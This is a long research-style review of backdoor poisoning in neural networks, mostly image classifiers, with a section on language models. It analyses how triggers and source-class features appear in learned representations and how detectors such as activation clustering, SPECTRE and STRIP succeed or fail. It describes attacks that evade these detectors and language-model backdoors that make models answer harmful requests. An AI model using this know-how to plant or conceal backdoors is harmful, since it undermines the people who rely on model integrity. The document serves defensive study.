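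Activation clustering has a mixed record on larger networks. In He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it stopped most patch attacks but hardly affected the blended trigger, which still worked 77% of the time on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the same defence cut the blended attack's success rate to 0.2%. This may be because a hundred poisoned images make up a much smaller share of a CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 images, than of a CIFAR-100 class, which has 500. On CIFAR-10, two-means clustering may therefore split the clean images instead. For models that process program code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that clustering failed against all three attacks tested. In one case, only 0.3% of the smaller cluster was poisoned. Like the collapse of Tamang's detector at 10% poisoning, these failures are stronger evidence against the method than against the hypothesis.

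Measurements of position are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) measured how similar triggered images were to the average target-class image at each layer of ResNet-18 and of MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on traffic signs. The triggered images moved towards the target class at a particular layer, usually the one that did most to identify clean target images or one of the two before it. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a two-dimensional plot of features from just before the final layer places most triggered CIFAR-10 images in the same region as clean target images. This plot suggests the opposite of Chen and colleagues' projection, though it can distort distances just as badly.

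Adversarial changes can return a triggered image to its original class. But in earlier work that Karayalçin and colleagues cite, changing the class of a triggered image took substantially more steps than changing the class of a clean one, so the triggered images were not just across the decision boundary.

A trigger can also cover the source-class features in the image. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* used sunglasses as the trigger in its face-recognition experiments. In the network's features, source-class people wearing sunglasses were closer to target-class people wearing sunglasses than to their own photographs without them. For one source class, the network relied on the area around the eyes, which the sunglasses covered. For another, it relied on the right cheek, and it could still detect distinctive features around the centre of the face when the sunglasses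 were on. How much of the source class survives may therefore depend on where the trigger falls, and experiments that put a pattern in the corner of a digit image would not show this.

Some later accounts of activation clustering omit the source class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains the method by saying that the network relies on the trigger for poisoned inputs and on the true features for clean ones. In this explanation, the trigger alone accounts for the second cluster.

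## The view that the trigger dominates

Tran and colleagues argue that training favours weights that amplify the sticker's signal from layer to layer, because the sticker predicts the label more reliably than most features of a photograph do. A branch may hide part of a sign, and many signs are red, but in a dirty-label attack the sticker appears only on images labelled "speed limit", so it predicts that label by itself. As the sticker's signal grows, the poisoned images move away from the clean speed-limit signs. On this account, a gap would appear even if the representations kept no features of the stop sign.

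*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes how the trigger could gain this advantage. Each training step combines the weight changes from a batch of images. The poisoned images all contain the same pattern, so their changes add up, whereas the changes from varied clean images partly cancel. The paper tested a network with two branches, one meant to absorb shortcuts. At the start, the training signal was about equally strong in both branches. Within six passes through the data, the signal in the shortcut branch dominated for poisoned images in all eight attacks, while the two signals stayed about equal for clean images. An ordinary network has no such branch, so it may not separate the trigger as clearly from everything else.

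Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out the amplification exactly for a very small model. Source inputs vary around a mean μ and target inputs around −μ. The attacker adds αv to a fraction π of the source inputs, where v is the trigger's direction and α its strength, and gives them the target label. The model's score is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and a positive score means the source class. Without the squared term, training tilts w against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α along v, so its score changes in proportion to πα². If the model can also learn the feature u, the best choice for detecting the poison is to turn u towards the trigger, and the effect then grows as πα⁴. An attacker who can poison only a hundredth as many inputs needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only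 about three times as strong in the second.

The calculation sets u to its ideal direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, u reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough for networks that could learn features than for those with frozen features. These results are good evidence for amplification. But the poisoned inputs in the model keep their full source component μ, which still shifts w·x towards the source class. The trigger overrides this shift by adding a larger term, so amplifying the trigger does not require any loss of source-class features.

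### Planes labelled as birds

Tran and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Their detector scored 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images with the same label along the direction of greatest variation. The clean and poisoned scores overlapped when computed from raw pixels but separated clearly when computed from activations near the end of the network. The pixel scores overlapped even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger around during training. The lengths of the activation vectors also overlapped substantially, so the clean and poisoned activations differed mainly in direction.

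The table gives their measurements for two triggers they designed by hand: a grey pixel on planes labelled as birds, and a brown pixel on cars labelled as cats. The largest singular value is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean along the direction of greatest variation. For the 5,000 clean birds it is 1,194, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 along that direction.

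| Images under the label | Shift in the mean | Three largest singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | – | 1,194; 1,116; 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 6.194 | 1,613; 1,207; 1,130 |
| Cats | – | 1,017; 892; 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 7.343 | 1,884; 1,031; 914 |

With the planes included, the second and third values nearly match the first and second values for birds alone. The cats show the same pattern. The poison apparently added one new direction of variation and left the existing ones almost unchanged.

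If poisoned images make up a share ε of a label, adding them moves the label's mean by ε(m_P − m_T), so dividing the size of that shift by ε gives the distance between the two means. Tran and colleagues report that 250 poisoned images were too few to plant these two backdoors reliably and that 500 were enough. So ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, and the two means are 11 × 6.194 ≈ 68 apart. For the cars, the distance is about 81.

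The singular values support this count. Groups of 5,000 and 500 images whose means are 68.1 apart contribute (5,000 × 500 / 5,500) × 68.1², or about 1,453², to the squared singular value. The measured total is 1,613², which leaves some room for variation within the groups. With 250 poisoned images, the distance would have to be 130, and the contribution would be about 2,007², more than the measured total.

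The remainder, 1,613² − 1,453², limits the standard deviation inside the groups to about 9.5 along the line between their means, so the means are at least seven standard deviations apart. That gap is only half the distance of at least 137 that Tran and colleagues' theorem requires, because the birds vary so much in other directions. The detector still did better than the theorem guarantees, missing between zero and seven of the 500 poisoned planes across three triggers.

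These results don't separate the trigger's contribution from that of the plane's features. The distance of 68 is the whole gap, m_P − m_T, and Tran and colleagues give no mean for planes without the trigger or for birds with it. The contrast between pixels and late activations doesn't separate the two contributions either, because training also had to separate thousands of clean planes from clean birds. It therefore amplified the features that distinguish planes from birds along with the trigger.

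Their runs with different triggers are more informative, because the source and target classes stay the same. With 250 poisoned planes, three triggers worked on 74.2%, 89.5% and 98.5% of test planes, and the detector missed 57, 14 and 0 of the poisoned images. With poisoned cars, the success rates were 83.3%, 95.1% and 96.5%, and it missed 24, 1 and 0. The detector therefore missed more poisoned images when the trigger was less successful. If plane features caused most of the gap, it should have missed fewer planes, because a poorly learned trigger would leave them looking more like planes and farther from the birds. *FLARE* similarly argues that detectors of this kind work partly because the backdoors are easy for networks to learn.

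In a closer comparison, Qi and colleagues blended a picture faintly over 150 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them. SPECTRE, the strongest detector they tested, found 96.4% of these poisoned images. When they blended the picture more faintly and used only a random half of the picture's 16 pieces on each poisoned image, SPECTRE found 67.3%. The attack worked on 89% of test images in both cases, since these always carried the full picture. The number of poisoned images and the way of labelling them had not changed, so the poisoned images must have become harder to separate because the trigger was weaker and more varied.

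Mądry, one of the researchers behind the original argument, later helped define "a strong signal" in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). The paper measures a feature's strength by how much adding one training image with that feature changes the network's output on images that have it. For each of eight attacks, the team estimated this by training 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. In seven attacks, ranking training images by their estimated contribution to the trigger's strength separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

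The exception was a dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning, which scored 0.61. Each training set held half of the data, which already included so many poisoned images that another made no difference. The score rose to 0.99 when each training set held 30% of the data. These results support the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, but the assumption compares the trigger only with features that occur in the same number of images. This excludes ordinary plane features, which occur in thousands of CIFAR-10 images. Strength in this sense is also an effect on the output, not a share of the gap.

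### How many source classes the attacker needs

Tang and colleagues varied the number of source classes from one to ten in a data set of 43 classes of German traffic signs. They pasted a small box onto signs from the source classes and relabelled those signs as class 0. After training the network, they added the box to test signs of every class and to random pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The table gives the share of each that the network assigned to class 0, averaged over five runs.

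| Source classes | Poisoned images | Triggered signs of all classes | Trigger-only pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 83.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 95.8% | 100% |

The last column is the experiment's best evidence for the trigger view. Even when every poisoned sign came from one class, the network assigned 98.7% of the trigger-only pictures to class 0. Those pictures contained no sign, so the box must have been sufficient without source-class features. This counts against a strict reading of Chen and colleagues' account, in which the network needs both source-class features and the trigger.

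Tang and colleagues also plotted the representations of poisoned signs from two source classes. The two groups were easy to tell apart in a network without the backdoor, but partly merged in the backdoored network, where they remained separate from the clean signs of class 0. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger largely determines the representation. However, the plot has only two dimensions, so it may hide a smaller difference between the source classes. Li and colleagues could still identify the true class of most triggered images in a larger network.

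The same table also supports a different reading, in which the true class had a large effect on whether the attack worked. With 200 poisoned signs from one source class, the box converted 99.6% of signs from that class but only 54.6% of signs overall. The rate for the other classes was somewhat lower than 54.6%, since the overall figure includes the source class.

The trigger-only pictures do not contradict this, because they contained almost no evidence for any other class. If the box adds six points to the score for class 0, that can be enough on a picture without a sign but too little on a warning sign whose own class leads by ten points. The high figure shows that the trigger works without source-class features, but not that it can outweigh the evidence for every other class.

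Using ten times as many poisoned images from the same class raised the overall rate only from 54.6% to 67.1%, whereas spreading those 2,000 images over ten classes raised it to 95.8%. When all the poisoned signs belong to one class, the training data fit two rules equally well: "the box means class 0" and "the box on this kind of sign means class 0". The results suggest that the network learned something between the two. With ten source classes, the second rule becomes much less useful. Tang and colleagues use the network's ability to combine trigger and content to build source-specific backdoors.

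In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) use a simple linear classifier to suggest why the source class keeps an advantage. They write the target class's weight vector as a sum of clean target inputs and a poisoned input. With an additive trigger, the poisoned input is a source image plus the trigger, so training adds both to the weights. A triggered source image then matches the target weights through both its source features and the trigger, while a triggered image from another class matches them only through the trigger. They also note that backdoors planted through a single source class often cause unintended misclassifications in other classes, much as in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

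Yang, Miller and Kesidis remove everything that lies in the span of the clean target inputs and use what remains to identify the backdoor. But the remainder can contain features of both the source image and the trigger, so a strong direction that clean target images lack is not by itself evidence that the trigger dominates.

### Outvoting the true class or bypassing it

Qi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a trigger could dominate. The network may learn a signal for the trigger strong enough to outweigh all other features. Or it may learn a separate shortcut rule that maps the trigger directly to the target class, regardless of the rest of the image. Qi and colleagues present both as heuristics and consider them complementary.

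The source-class residue depends on which explanation is correct. In the invented traffic-sign example, outvoting could give a poisoned stop sign the representation (10, 0, 21), with its stop-sign features intact. Setting the sticker coordinate to zero makes the network output "stop sign" again. A shortcut could give (0, 0, 9), with scores of 0 and 4.5, and setting the sticker coordinate to zero would then leave no features to classify.

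A shortcut requires more than the final layer, which only adds up weighted activations and so cannot give the octagon weight on clean signs and none on signs with a sticker. For the octagon to have no influence, an earlier layer must suppress it whenever the sticker is present, or shift it into the final layer's null space. The sticker's contribution could also be so large that no sign has a big enough lead to overcome it, which would make the two explanations hard to tell apart. A shortcut therefore makes the residue irrelevant to the decision but may not remove it.

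An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the trigger fixed and varying the image underneath. If the trigger outweighs the evidence for the true class, images with stronger evidence for that class should receive the target class less often. If the network uses a shortcut, the strength of that evidence should make no difference. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, describes triggered inputs as always receiving the target class whatever their content. In Tang and colleagues' result with one source class, nearly half of the triggered signs received some other label, which does not fit that description. The result with ten source classes comes much closer. He and colleagues observed that images more typical of their true class ended up farther from the target class, which also fits the explanation that the trigger outweighs the evidence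 for the true class.

Granziol's measurements partly support a shortcut. The trigger reduced the spread within all ten classes in Granziol's network, whereas a uniform shift would have left it unchanged. For cats the spread fell from 2.6 to 1.2, so the network suppressed much of what normally distinguishes one cat from another. For trucks it fell only from 1.9 to 1.7. Outvoting alone would not require a reduction, but a full bypass should have affected trucks about as much as cats.

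The trigger's signal was not especially large in this network either. The mean representation of triggered aeroplanes, which already belong to the target class, has length 6.7, compared with 5.2 for clean aeroplanes. The two means are 1.9 apart, so by the law of cosines the angle between them is about 11 degrees. The means of other clean classes are roughly 57 to 72 degrees from the clean aeroplane mean. On these images, the trigger mostly strengthened the aeroplane representation and added little in any new direction.

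A dominant trigger can produce gaps of very different sizes. In Tran and colleagues' network, the gap between poisoned planes and clean birds is 86% as long as the birds' mean vector. In Granziol's network, the gaps between triggered images of other classes and clean aeroplanes are 21% to 35% as long as the aeroplanes' mean vector. The networks differ in depth, and Tran and colleagues measured a slightly earlier layer, which may explain some of the difference.

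### Language and image-text models

In language models, a trigger can be an ordinary word. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. In 3% of the lists, a positive trigger word such as "love" came before negative words. When the researchers compared activations for pairs of words after the first layer, ordinary pairs clustered by sentiment, but pairs containing the trigger formed a separate cluster that was absent in a model without the backdoor. The trigger therefore had a different representation from other positive words. However, the measurement comes from an early layer, and the trigger makes up half of each two-word input, far more than a small patch does in an image.

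*Backdoor Collapse*, a 2025 study of larger language models, added two triggers to a model that already had a backdoor. In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer, inputs with the new triggers lay close to inputs with the original one, although the trigger phrases and the outputs they produced differed. By the final layer, the model may therefore represent something common to active backdoors more than the particular words that activate them.

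*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests. In the middle layers, the representations of harmful prompts with the trigger moved away from those of other harmful prompts and towards those of harmless ones. Harmfulness corresponds to the source class here, and the trigger seems to have both added a signal and weakened the representation of harmfulness.

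Image-text models, which learn matching representations for pictures and captions, behave differently. *InverTune* (2025) studied an attack designed to bring poisoned pictures closer to the target class, but triggered pictures still formed a new cluster separate from that class.

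## The view that the training labels decide the balance

Tang and colleagues attribute the trigger's dominance to how attackers usually label their images. In an ordinary dirty-label attack, every sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit", so the network can fit the data without considering the sign underneath. If only the stop signs with stickers are labelled "speed limit", and the data also include warning signs with stickers that keep their correct label, a network that relied on the sticker alone would get the warning signs wrong. To fit all the labels, it has to combine the sticker with features of the stop sign.

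On this view, the training labels determine whether source-class features or the trigger dominates, and neither does so inherently. The network uses source-class features when it needs them to predict the label and relies mainly on the trigger when the trigger is enough.

### Source-specific backdoors

Tang and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs. Mislabelled signs with the trigger, all from one source class, made up 2% of the training data. Correctly labelled signs with the trigger, from other classes, made up another 0.1%. The network misclassified 97.0% of triggered test signs from the source class, but 12.1% of those from other classes. With more correctly labelled triggered signs in training, the rate for other classes fell to 4.7%, close to the 3–4% of clean signs that these networks misclassified. The rate for the source class stayed between 96% and 98%.

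When the training data held a similar number of mislabelled signs from one class but no correctly labelled signs with the trigger, the trigger made the network assign the target label to about 60% of test signs across all classes. The drop to 12.1% therefore came from about 40 correctly labelled signs with the trigger, in a training set of 39,209 images. Even with them, about 95% of the training signs with the trigger had the target label. If the trigger's influence depended only on how well it predicts the label, a fall from 100% to 95% should have made little difference. The network apparently responded to its errors on those 40 images, and the source class was a simple way to tell them from the rest.

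The network may also have learned a general rule rather than a few exceptions. When Tang and colleagues later tested detectors against these backdoors, the correctly labelled signs with the trigger came from only two of the 42 other classes. If that was also true in the first experiment, the network must have learned to tie the trigger's effect to the source class, not merely to ignore the trigger on two others.

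Tests of the detector STRIP provide further evidence that the prediction depends on the source class. STRIP blends each input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A source-agnostic trigger usually still works after blending, so STRIP could catch 95% of triggered traffic signs while wrongly flagging only 1.8% of clean ones. Against source-specific backdoors, the false-alarm rate at the same detection rate rose to 75.4%. Tang and colleagues then blended the inputs only with clean images from the source class, which restored some of the missing source-class features. The false-alarm rate fell to 54.2%, and in a similar test on CIFAR-10 it fell from 21.6% to 11.3%.

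However, the labels do not fully determine what the network uses. Without correctly labelled signs, the trigger alone was enough to fit the labels, yet it still worked much better on the source class than on others. In Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's work, dogs and aeroplanes also stayed separate under a shared label. The labels seem to set a minimum for how much the network uses source-class features, and it may use or keep more.

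### Closer groups despite greater dependence on the source class

Tang and colleagues also projected the representations of images with the target label onto the two directions in which they vary most. The clean and poisoned images formed separate groups when the backdoor was source-agnostic but overlapped when it was source-specific. A small trigger in the centre of the image produced the most overlap, but only when the training data included correctly labelled images with the trigger.

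This is puzzling because the decision now depends more on the features of the stop sign, and clean stop signs look nothing like clean speed-limit signs. If the network needs those features, one might expect the poisoned images to lie farther from the clean speed-limit signs rather than closer.

The two earlier views each explain part of this result. Chen and colleagues argue that the network recognises source-class features together with the trigger, which fits a source-specific backdoor better than the attacks they studied. But they also expect poisoned images to stay close to their source class, and so away from the target class. Tran and colleagues' argument explains the smaller gap, since a trigger that no longer determines the label should be amplified less. It does not explain how such a weak trigger still converts 97% of source-class signs to the target class.

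The identity for the gap, m_P − m_T = (m_S − m_T) + d, shows how both halves can be true. In the invented example, clean stop signs are at (10, 0, 0), clean speed-limit signs at (0, 10, 0) and poisoned stop signs at (6, 3, 9). The sticker moves the stop signs by 10.3, which leaves a gap of 12.9. If a source-specific backdoor instead puts the poisoned stop signs at (2, 8, 2), the sticker moves them slightly farther, by 11.5, but the gap is only 3.5 because nearly all of the movement is towards the clean speed-limit signs. On a warning sign, the sticker might add only 2 to the sticker coordinate, which raises the "speed limit" score by one point, too little to overcome a ten-point lead for "warning".

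In this version of the example, the decision depends heavily on the source class, but few source-class features remain in the penultimate-layer representation. An earlier layer can detect the octagon and the sticker together, and later layers can then replace the stop-sign features with speed-limit features. The dependence appears in d, which is large for stop signs and small for warning signs, but not necessarily in the residue.

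This is a problem for the claim that the labels determine the residue. The gap is the sum of the source-class residue, m_P − m_Q, and the trigger's effect on speed-limit signs, m_Q − m_T. If the two groups had merged, both terms would be close to zero unless they cancelled each other. If both were close to zero, correct labels on some images with the trigger would have reduced the residue, but the simplest version of this view predicts an increase.

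The projection shows that the gap no longer stands out against the ordinary variation among the images. As with Chen and colleagues' plot, though, a gap may still exist in the full space, so the projection does not prove that the groups have merged.

Qi and colleagues also found that correctly labelled images with the trigger can weaken the separation. However, they note that source-specific poisons still form a visibly separate group when the network trains with standard data augmentation, such as random flips and crops.

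Correct labels on altered images also don't always make the groups hard to separate. *FLARE* includes an attack that slightly warps each poisoned image and adds other images with similar warps and correct labels. Activation clustering still found 90.4% of the poisoned images when they all had the same target label. In this case, the network can fit the labels by learning the exact warp that marks the poison, so it doesn't have to use the source class.

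### Two identities under one label

Tang and colleagues showed that the groups from source-specific backdoors remain distinct in the full representation space. They write the representation of a clean image from class t as

r = μ_t + ε,

where μ_t is the identity of the class, the part that all its images share, and ε is variation such as lighting or pose. They assume that ε follows the same distribution in every class, an assumption that Yang and colleagues also point out. A set of clean images can then show how much variation to expect under any label.

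A poisoned label has two identities, μ_1 for its clean images and μ_2 for its poisoned ones. The method divides the images at random into two groups and estimates an identity for each. It then finds the direction that best separates the groups, v = S_ε⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_2), where S_ε is the covariance matrix of the variation. It reassigns each image according to which side of the dividing line it falls on, and repeats the steps after the random division until the groups stop changing. Because S_ε⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which clean images vary a lot, the method can reveal a gap that a plot of the most variable directions would miss.

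The method then tests whether two identities fit the images much better than one. Two will always fit at least as well, so Tang and colleagues compare the improvement for each label with the improvement for the others. In 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors, this test wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean traffic-sign labels at a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% at the same detection rate, although it wrongly flagged 0% when the backdoors were source-agnostic. The test also identified the poisoned label in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and a 101-layer network trained on faces, so the remaining gap is not limited to small networks.

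In the model, a group's "identity" is whatever its images have in common. The term does not imply that the second group is recognisable by its true class. Poisoned stop signs share both an octagon and a sticker, so μ_2 includes the network's response to each.

The mathematics of the test leads to the same conclusion. If the method sorts the images correctly, the improvement in fit is approximately

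J = n p(1 − p) (m_P − m_T)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (m_P − m_T),

where n is the number of images with the label and p is the poisoned share. J depends only on the whole gap, measured relative to ordinary variation. In the invented example, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, the poisoned stop signs at (6, 3, 9) have a squared gap of about 90 on this scale. A group at (0, 10, 9.5) has no stop-sign features and differs from clean speed-limit signs only in the sticker coordinate, but its squared gap is also about 90. The test would produce the same result for both.

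A class can have a second identity without a trigger. In the face-recognition data, people whose photographs included both baby and adult pictures had higher scores than other clean classes, though well below the poisoned ones. The assumption of shared variation may also fail for poisoned images, since the trigger reduced the spread within every class in Granziol's network. An experimenter would have to compare μ_2 with the means of clean stop signs and of speed-limit signs with stickers to learn what the second identity consists of.

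### When each class has a different target

In an all-to-all attack, such as Chen and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits, the trigger moves each class to a different label, so the network has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger.

*FLARE* provides several signs that networks use the source class in all-to-all attacks. An 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 learned the all-to-all backdoor later than the ordinary classes, but learned an all-to-one backdoor, which has one target for all classes, sooner. With a patch as the trigger, maps of the image regions that most affected the prediction highlighted the patch in the all-to-one attack and much of the rest of the image in the all-to-all attack. The all-to-all attacks also worked less often, as expected if they fail whenever the network misidentifies the source class. On a harder data set with 200 classes, three all-to-all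 attacks succeeded on only 23–49% of test images, compared with at least 96% for the same triggers with a single target.

The table gives *FLARE*'s results for CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, including the share of poisoned images that activation clustering found.

| Trigger | Attack success, one target | Attack success, different targets | Poison found, one target | Poison found, different targets |
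|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 83.4% | 99.5% | 0.04% |
| Faintly blended picture | 100% | 85.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slight warp | 97.8% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0% |
| Faint pattern that differs between images | 100% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues' near-perfect clustering of digits seems to contradict the last column, but network depth may explain the difference. In *FLARE*'s plots for the patch, the separation visible at the sixth and tenth layers fades in deeper ones. The network may identify the source class and the trigger in its middle layers and then convert the result into the new label. Ahlers and colleagues likewise note that the difference between clean and poisoned inputs can be largest before the final layer. Chen and colleagues' digit network was much shallower, so its last hidden layer may be more like a middle layer of the larger network.

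The data may also matter, because handwritten digits vary much less within a class than photographs do, so a gap of the same size stands out more. The share of poisoned images under each label also differs between the two kinds of attack. At a 10% poisoning rate in *FLARE*, poisoned images make up about half of the images under a single target label, but only about a tenth of those under each label when the targets differ. This difference in share is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tamang's clustering found most of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images when they made up about 9% of a single target label.

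The detector's errors suggest that the last hidden layer still partly separated clean images from poisoned ones. In the all-to-all attacks, activation clustering flagged about 10% of the clean images and almost none of the poisoned ones. If the two groups had been thoroughly mixed, it should have flagged about 10% of both. It flagged about 4,500 images, which is also the number of clean images under each label. The detector may have separated the clean and poisoned images under one label almost perfectly, then flagged the clean cluster by mistake.

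*FLARE*'s own detector found between 95.8% and 100% of the poisoned images in seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. It combines unusually high or low activations from many layers and can leave out the deepest ones, so its success shows that poisoned and clean images differ in at least some layers, but doesn't show that the difference persists to the final layer.

All-to-all attacks also offer a way to isolate the trigger's part of the gap. Let m_k be the mean of clean images from class k, and d_k the trigger displacement for that class. If the trigger moves each class to the next label, the gap under label k + 1 is

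(m_k − m_{k+1}) + d_k.

The class differences cancel when averaged over all the labels, because each mean appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the average trigger displacement. If the poisoned images merged completely with the clean ones under every label, this average would be zero, even though the trigger changed the label of every image. A clearly non-zero average would mean that the trigger adds something common to all classes, whatever the underlying image. Ahlers and colleagues' definition allows both possibilities because it lets the displacement vary from input to input.

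## Whether the true class can be recovered late in the network

If the trigger shifted every image's representation by the same vector, subtracting that vector would restore the original representation and the network's original answer. If the trigger gave all images the same representation, subtracting a single vector could not recover their different originals. Ahlers and colleagues tried this subtraction at several depths of backdoored networks, which helps show whether source-class features survive into the late layers.

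### Subtracting the average displacement

The networks were PreActResNets, image classifiers that consist of a first convolutional layer followed by four blocks of further layers. Ahlers and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and studied five depths: the output of the first convolutional layer and the output of each block. At each depth, they averaged the trigger displacement over 100 pairs of images,

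b = (1/100) Σ [h(x_i with trigger) − h(x_i)],

where h(x) is the vector of activations at that depth. They subtracted b from the activations of triggered images, ran the remaining layers with their weights unchanged, and counted how many images received their true label.

The table gives these source-recovery rates for the 18-layer network. Depth 5 is the output of the last block.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10, depth 5 | CIFAR-10, best depth | Traffic signs, depth 5 | Traffic signs, best depth |
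|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 78.6% | 91.7% (depth 2) | 73.6% | 96.5% (depth 3) |
| Blended | Faintly blended picture | 50.6% | 93.0% (depth 1) | 25.7% | 95.6% (depth 1) |
| Bpp | Reduced range of colours | 66.6% | 85.7% (depth 3) | 33.6% | 85.0% (depth 3) |
| FTrojan | Faint pattern of set frequencies | 38.9% | 93.5% (depth 1) | 9.7% | 97.9% (depth 1) |
| InputAware | Pattern that differs between images | 88.1% | 88.1% (depth 5) | 84.1% | 84.1% (depth 5) |
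| WaNet | Slight warp | 60.0% | 89.7% (depth 3) | 48.5% | 96.1% (depth 3) |
| Blind | Pattern planted through the training code | 4.3% | 76.5% (depth 3) | 48.5% | 57.0% (depth 2) |

Without the correction, at most 7.1% of triggered images received their true label, except with Blind on traffic signs, where 41.2% did. That network failed to train properly and classified only 57.3% of clean signs correctly, so its results are weak evidence about backdoors.

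If the trigger had erased the true class by depth 5, subtracting one fixed vector from the activations could recover the true class for at most 1/9 of the images, or 11%. Triggered cats and triggered trucks would have the same distribution of activations at that depth. The two distributions would still be identical after the subtraction, and the later layers could not make them differ. The share q_c of corrected images that the network labels as class c would therefore be the same for every source class. With nine equally common source classes, the recovery rate would be (q_1 + … + q_9)/9, which is at most 1/9 because the shares add up to at most 1.

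Six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 are far above this limit, so a source-class residue must have been present at depth 5. On traffic signs, the limit is the share of the most common sign, about 6%. FTrojan's 9.7% is only slightly higher, but the other attacks that trained properly reached 25.7% to 84.1%.

The residue must also resemble the features of clean images, because the remaining weights were those the network uses for clean images. The earlier detector that matched triggered CIFAR-10 images to their true class could use any consistent difference between triggered images, so it did not require this resemblance.

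BadNets gives all triggered images the same target label, so the network could fit its training labels without representing the images' true classes. A recovery rate of 78.6% therefore suggests that source-class features can remain even when the labels make them unnecessary.

Source-class features also remained in a deeper, 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, where recovery of the true class at depth 5 was 84.5% for BadNets and 59.2% for FTrojan. Averaged over the six attacks other than Blind, recovery was 67.3%, compared with 63.8% in the 18-layer network.

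Depth 5 is not quite the penultimate-layer representation. It still has a separate set of activations for each position in the image, which the network averages in a step called pooling. Averaging is linear, so

pool(h − b) = pool(h) − pool(b).

In versions of this architecture where only pooling and the final linear layer follow the last block, subtracting b before pooling gives exactly the same class scores as subtracting its average after pooling. The residue must therefore also be present in the penultimate-layer representation. Other versions apply a non-linear function before pooling, so the two subtractions are not equivalent and some of the residue could be lost at that step.

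### Why low recovery does not show erasure

The true class can be present at a depth where subtracting the average displacement recovers few images. For InputAware on CIFAR-10, this subtraction recovered only 2.7% of images at depth 1, but 88.1% at depth 5. All information reaching depth 5 passes through depth 1, so the true class must have been present there too. The correction failed at depth 1 because InputAware's pattern differs between images, and the average displacement fits few of them. Similarly, recovery for Bpp rose from 0.7% at depth 1 to 85.7% at depth 3.

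High recovery at depth 1 is unsurprising for a trigger that adds a fixed pattern δ to every image. A convolution W is linear, so W(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ, which is the same for all images. Subtracting Wδ removes the trigger before the network has processed it much. This probably explains why recovery for FTrojan at depth 1 was within 0.1 percentage points of the network's accuracy on clean images.

Later layers are nonlinear, so the same trigger can shift different images in different ways. The fall from 93.5% to 38.9% for FTrojan may therefore reflect a loss of source-class features, an average vector that fits individual images less well, or both. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that correction works best after the trigger produces a stable shift but before later layers discard the image's content.

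A simple model shows how recovery can fail even when some residue remains. Let m_c be the clean mean of source class c, and m the mean over all source classes. Suppose the trigger moves images towards a common point t and shrinks the differences between their classes to a fraction k. Triggered images of class c then have mean t + k(m_c − m), and the average displacement is t − m. Subtracting it gives

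m + k(m_c − m).

If k is 1, the correction restores each class exactly. If k is 0, it puts every image at m.

Suppose the final layer gives the point m a score of 3 for "stop sign" and 4 for "speed limit", and gives the average clean stop sign scores of 10 and 0. After correction, the average triggered stop sign scores 3 + 7k for "stop sign" and 4 − 4k for "speed limit", so the network outputs "stop sign" if k is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If only 5% of the class difference remains (k = 0.05), the scores are 3.35 and 3.8, and the correction fails because the network still outputs "speed limit".

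The same example shows that high recovery does not require a large residue, because the network would give the average stop sign its true label with 10% of the class difference left. A high recovery rate would therefore be compatible with most of the wide range of residues that Granziol's distances allow.

Blind may strongly shrink the differences between classes on CIFAR-10. Ahlers and colleagues tested a version of their method that estimates the displacement by subtracting the mean of a set of clean images from the mean of the triggered images seen so far. When only one triggered image has been seen, subtracting this estimate moves it exactly to the clean mean, which the network assigned to the target class for Blind. If the trigger had moved all images close together, subtracting the average displacement would put them near the clean mean, and they would keep the target label. Recovery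 was 69.0% at depth 4 but only 4.3% at depth 5, so the last block either shrank the class differences sharply or moved images in too many different ways for one vector to correct.

### Correcting the activations in every layer

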